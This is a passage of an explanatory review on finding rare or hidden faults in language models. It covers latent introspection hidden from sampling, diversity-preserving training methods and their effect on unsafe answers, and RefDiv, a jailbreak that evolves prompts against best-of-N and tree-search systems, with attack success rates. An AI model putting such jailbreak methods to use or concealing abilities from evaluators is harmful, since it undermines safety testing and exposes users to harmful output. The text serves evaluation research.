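*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) describes an ability that nobody deliberately hid. The researchers tested whether a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could detect changes to its internal activations. While the model processed the first part of a conversation, they added a pattern representing a concept such as love or bread. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought.

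The probability of answering "yes" to a plain question was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. An evaluator relying on sampling would need about 39,000 answers with an injection and as many without to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Raising the temperature to 2 would increase the probabilities to about 5.2% and 4.3%, so "yes" would still be almost as common without an injection.

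The signal was much stronger inside the model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into token probabilities. Around layers 58 to 62 of 64, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. This shows that information about the injection was present, but not that the model recognised it as an injection.

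Changing the prompt revealed some of the ability. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier internal states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one. They tried 24 prompts, combining four ways of asking with six choices of background text. Accuracy, averaged over cases with and without an injection, ranged from about chance to 84%.

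The best prompt asked vaguely whether any concept seemed "particularly salient" and came with meaningless filler text. Few evaluators would have guessed that combination, which supports searching over varied prompts. But the vague question may be easier, because the model could answer it from the concept's lingering effect without detecting the interference.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't claim that hidden abilities of this kind are common. Their results also show that a prompt that helps one model can hurt another. The document that helped the Qwen model lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so an evaluator who reused it could have wrongly concluded that Llama lacked the ability.

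## Should diversity be kept during training?

The searches described so far try to work around a finished model's narrow range of answers. A developer could instead train the model to keep its answers varied. Several training methods do this, often with a small loss of quality. Researchers developed them mainly for creative writing, brainstorming and problem-solving, but have not tested whether they make hidden failures easier to find.

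### Preferring rare answers that are good

Developers who use direct preference optimisation (DPO) often pair the answer that a reward model scores highest with the one it scores lowest. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed only how the pairs are chosen.

1. Sample a pool of answers to a prompt and score each one with a reward model.
2. Form a top set and a bottom set. A setting ρ determines how much of the range of scores each covers. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, the top set holds answers that score at least 7 and the bottom set those that score at most 3.
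3. Take the most unusual answer from the top set, y_c, and the most ordinary one from the bottom set, y_r.
4. Train on this pair with the ordinary DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β ln[π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

Here π_ref is the reference model, β controls how far training moves away from it, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, its words are rare in the pool, or another language model selects it.

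In one test, Llama-3.1-8B had to invent a person's first name, city of birth and job 10,000 times. It chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues divided the number of different names by the number of valid answers, and did the same for cities and jobs. The average of the three ratios was 24% for the original model, 9% after DPO on freshly sampled answers and 54% after DivPO. These figures understate DivPO's gain over the original model, because only 46% of the original model's answers were valid and a smaller set contains fewer repeats.

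In another test, the models listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower for quality. The original Llama model then wrote full stories from these words. The stories based on DivPO's lists used only 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and scored 2.3% lower for quality.

### Splitting the KL penalty

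Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, changed the training objective itself. The KL penalty is a difference between two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is high when the model often gives answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The entropy H(π) is high when the model's answers are varied. Ordinary training gives both the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, α, and maximises

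E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary KL-regularised objective. A larger α changes the optimum by raising each answer's probability under the ordinary optimum to the power β/α and rescaling. This is the same as sampling whole answers from the ordinary optimum at a temperature of α/β.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer to another, and the reference model gives both the same probability. With α = 0.1, a typical strength for the ordinary penalty, the optimal model gives the popular answer about a million times as often as the other. The ratio falls to 16 to 1 with α = 0.5, and to 4 to 1 with α = 1, which matches the raters' split.

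Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and paired each of three measures of diversity with each of three measures of quality. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO at a higher temperature for all nine pairs, and beat other sampling methods, such as top-p, for six. The loss in quality depends on the setting and grows with α.

With up to 128 tries per mathematics problem, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school problems, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO and needed only 84 tries to match DPO's 128-try result.

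### Training one model to play several roles

*Mode-conditioned* training makes variety something a user can switch on. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a version called MoDA, which puts one of six role numbers in the system prompt. The numbers have no meaning at first. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each prompt once in every role, and answer i receives the reward

r_i = λ_q q_i + λ_d g_i d_i + penalties

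Here q_i is the reward for quality, and d_i is the distance in meaning from answer i to the nearest of the other five. The weights λ_q and λ_d balance the two. The gate g_i is 1 if the answer's quality score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a poor answer gets no reward for being different. The penalties discourage excessive length, switching language and faulty formatting.

The threshold depends on how the original model handles the same prompt. Five of its answers give a lowest score s_min, a mean s̄ and a highest score s_max, and the threshold is

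τ = s_min + a(s_max − s̄)

where a is a constant. When the researchers rewarded diversity alone, the answers became very varied but their quality collapsed.

Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades when asked 100 times for a shade of blue before this training, and 40 afterwards. Its average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Those tests didn't use the role numbers, so they don't measure how varying the answers affects their quality. The table shows tasks that used the roles. Diversity is the average distance in meaning between answers, and each task has its own quality scale.

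| Task for Qwen3-8B | Diversity before | Diversity after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | 0.22 | 0.47 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| The same, with reasoning first | 0.26 | 0.80 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| Scientific hypotheses | 0.14 | 0.55 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| Ideas for new papers | 0.16 | 0.18 | 4.25 | 3.96 |

On open-ended questions, quality rose when the model answered without reasoning, but fell by almost a third when it reasoned first. For paper ideas, quality fell and diversity hardly changed.

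### Varied good answers and unsafe answers

More variety among good answers doesn't necessarily mean more unsafe ones. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, gives the example of a question about severe chronic pain, where a good model would offer a range of treatments but consistently leave out dangerous doses.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 to some request is unsafe and all the others are the same refusal. Training might replace that refusal with 50 different good answers and leave the unsafe share unchanged. An evaluator who draws 1,000 samples would still have only about a 10% chance of seeing an unsafe answer. The unsafe answer could even become harder to find with Hajra and colleagues' selection method, which relies on refusals resembling one another. Varied refusals could take places in the sample that would otherwise go to the unsafe answer.

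The unsafe share may change, though, and the methods would affect it differently. DivPO's effect depends on its reward model. If that model mistakenly gives an unsafe answer a high score, DivPO may choose that answer over ordinary good ones because it is rare. If the score is correctly low, DivPO may still train against a more common bad answer instead. Ordinary DPO would train against the unsafe answer if it had the lowest score in the pool.

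MoDA's gate has a similar weakness. Suppose four of the original model's answers are refusals that score 10 and the fifth is an unsafe answer that scores 2. With a = 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (10 − 8.4) = 2.8. A new unsafe answer that scores 3 would pass the threshold and earn a reward for being different, although a refusal would earn a larger reward for quality.

Soft Preference Learning has no gate, so its optimum flattens the whole distribution. In the earlier example of KL-regularised training, a penalty of β = 0.1 reduced harmful answers to 1 in 88,000. If there were only one harmful and one harmless answer, doubling α to 0.2 would raise the harmful answer's probability to about 1 in 300. Slocum and colleagues did not measure whether real unsafe answers become more common in this way.

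Inverse probability scaling, the remedy in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, divides an answer's reward by how often that answer occurs. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. If a safe answer has a reward of 1 and an unsafe one has a reward of 0.1, the unsafe answer comes up about 9% of the time. Developers would have to give unsafe answers a reward of exactly zero to remove them.

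*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to preserve the range of content that a model learned in pretraining. The method adds labels for features such as topic and action to the pretraining documents. During fine-tuning, the model learns to write answers that fit given labels, but the training doesn't directly change how it chooses labels. The largest model trained this way, with 2.5 billion parameters, closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between the fine-tuned and base models. But a refusal is also a choice of content, so if the labels cover that choice, preserving the pretraining pattern could work against teaching the model to refuse.

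### Evaluators, users or both

If evaluators and users send the same prompts to the same model with the same settings, training that makes an unsafe answer more likely will make both groups see it more often. Suppose training raises its probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. An evaluator then needs about 3,000 samples instead of 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it, but users who send a million such requests will get about 1,000 unsafe answers instead of 10. The change helps users only if developers find and fix the fault before release, and the fix may make the model's outputs less diverse again.

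MoDA might let evaluators test the model with role numbers while users talk to it without them. A failure found in one role would show that the model can fail that way, but not how often it does so without the role. Anyone who can write the system prompt could also switch the roles on. The model's accuracy without roles changed during training, so its safety without them may have changed too. *Forty Shades of Blue* names the risk that answers become more varied but also unsafe or misleading, and doesn't measure it.

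No published study seems to have trained a model for diversity and then measured how well evaluators find its hidden failures. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), a survey of uniform answers in general, calls how to make AI safe without making it homogeneous "understudied". Two studies come close by measuring both diversity and safety.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with four methods. The resulting models had similar overall diversity but differed in safety, so a model's diversity score is a poor guide to its safety. DPO and PPO (a form of reinforcement learning) did best on safety, and ORPO did worst.

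*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on text from one language model with models fine-tuned on text from several. Using several sources limited the loss of variety in wording, but its effect on safety was mixed. When the text came from small models, two Llama models gave more harmful answers after training on a single source than after training on several. In some tests with text from larger models, training on several sources led to more harmful answers to disguised requests. Both studies counted harmful answers, which measures the risk to users more directly than how hard it is for an evaluator to find a rare fault.

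Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model with a known rare fault, one for diversity and the other in the ordinary way. For each copy, they would then measure how many samples an evaluator needs to find the fault and how often the fault appears in ordinary use.

### When a pool of answers loses its variety

*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful outputs became more common as variety fell, but in a different setting. It studied test-time scaling, in which a system uses extra computing power to produce several candidate answers and return the best. One version, best-of-N, generates N answers and uses a reward model to choose one. Another uses a tree search that repeatedly criticises and revises answers.

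Their method, RefDiv, evolves prompts for 520 harmful requests. At first it favours prompts whose candidate answers resemble phrases of agreement, then it gradually shifts to favouring prompts whose candidate answers have low entropy, meaning that they use much the same tokens. They compare RefDiv with AutoDAN, an older evolutionary method that doesn't target diversity. The table shows the attack success rates and the correlation between entropy and success.

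| Model | Best of 8: AutoDAN | Best of 8: RefDiv | Tree search: AutoDAN | Tree search: RefDiv | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 46.5% | 83.1% | 96.7% | −0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.3% | 97.6% | 100% | 100% | −0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.9% | 92.6% | 90.4% | 98.9% | −0.61 |

In successful attacks, entropy fell by only 2% to 5% on average. These correlations don't show that low variety caused the harm, because RefDiv also steered the answers towards agreement. A prompt that makes a model comply every time both lowers entropy and raises the success rate. Nahin and colleagues did not test a version of RefDiv that reduced variety without this steering. They also counted successes by searching for refusal phrases, a method that Nguyen and colleagues found could greatly overstate success.

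Varied candidates can make a best-of-N system safer if its reward model scores safe answers higher than unsafe ones. Suppose each of eight candidates has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and the system always picks a safe one when there is one. Then 0.4% of outputs are unsafe if the candidates are independent, compared with 50% if all eight are copies of one answer. But if the reward model scores unsafe answers higher, perhaps because they seem more helpful, independent candidates make 99.6% of outputs unsafe. In practice, using a reward model trained on safety data reduced RefDiv's success rate on Llama with best-of-8 from 46.5% to 27%.

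Diversity collapse in training changes the model's weights, whereas RefDiv changes only the prompt. Safety training also tends to concentrate answers to harmful requests on refusals, while RefDiv concentrates them on compliance. If a prompt makes nearly every candidate unsafe, an evaluator needs only one or two samples to see the problem. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* is therefore evidence about choosing among candidates, and doesn't show that a model with narrow training is more dangerous or harder to examine.

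### Testing the base model or an earlier checkpoint

Evaluators could also keep the training method unchanged and test the model before post-training makes its answers less diverse. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B on real user prompts. The base model's answers were 3.15 times as diverse, but the post-trained model's answers scored 5.95 times as high for quality. An evaluator would therefore see a wider range of answers from the base model, but many would be poor.

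The gap in variety between base and post-trained versions also widens as models get larger. Springer and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Stories from base models became more varied with size, while those from post-trained models generally became less varied. With larger models, a search of the base version therefore has more behaviours to find, but its results are a weaker guide to how the released version behaves.

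A checkpoint from partway through post-training may be closer to the released model, but it helps only if the model loses its variety after that point. The Think version of Olmo 3 lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, so its later checkpoints would add little variety.

In principle, an evaluator could also use the base model to measure a rare behaviour in the released one, by having it replace the deliberately unsafe version in Angell and colleagues' importance sampling. If 20% of the base model's answers are harmful and the released model is 20,000 times less likely to write each of them, the released model gives those answers 1 time in 100,000. But the two models may write so differently that a few answers dominate the estimate, or that the base model never produces the harmful answers the released model would give.

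What an evaluator can conclude depends on testing both versions with the same prompts.

| Earlier version | Released model | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the behaviour | Shows the behaviour | Later training did not remove it |
| Shows the behaviour | No case in the sample | It may be rare, need another prompt or new weights, or be gone |
| No case in the sample | Shows the behaviour | Later training may have added it or made it more common |
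| No case in the sample | No case in the sample | Neither version shows it often on these prompts |

A harmful answer from a base model is weak evidence of a hidden fault, since the model has not been trained to refuse. A failure to answer is also weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, because it may not have followed the instruction.

Later training can also introduce faults. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports tests of a Mistral model after each pass through Dolly, a general set of instructions and answers. The average and highest toxicity of its answers to harmful requests rose with fine-tuning, as did the variation between answers. The researchers tested a single trained model five times at each stage, so the result may not hold for every training run. It still shows that an evaluator can't clear a released model by testing only an earlier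 version. Hajra and colleagues suggest their sampling method, which needs fewer resources, partly because resource-intensive red-teaming can't run often enough to catch safety losses between checkpoints.
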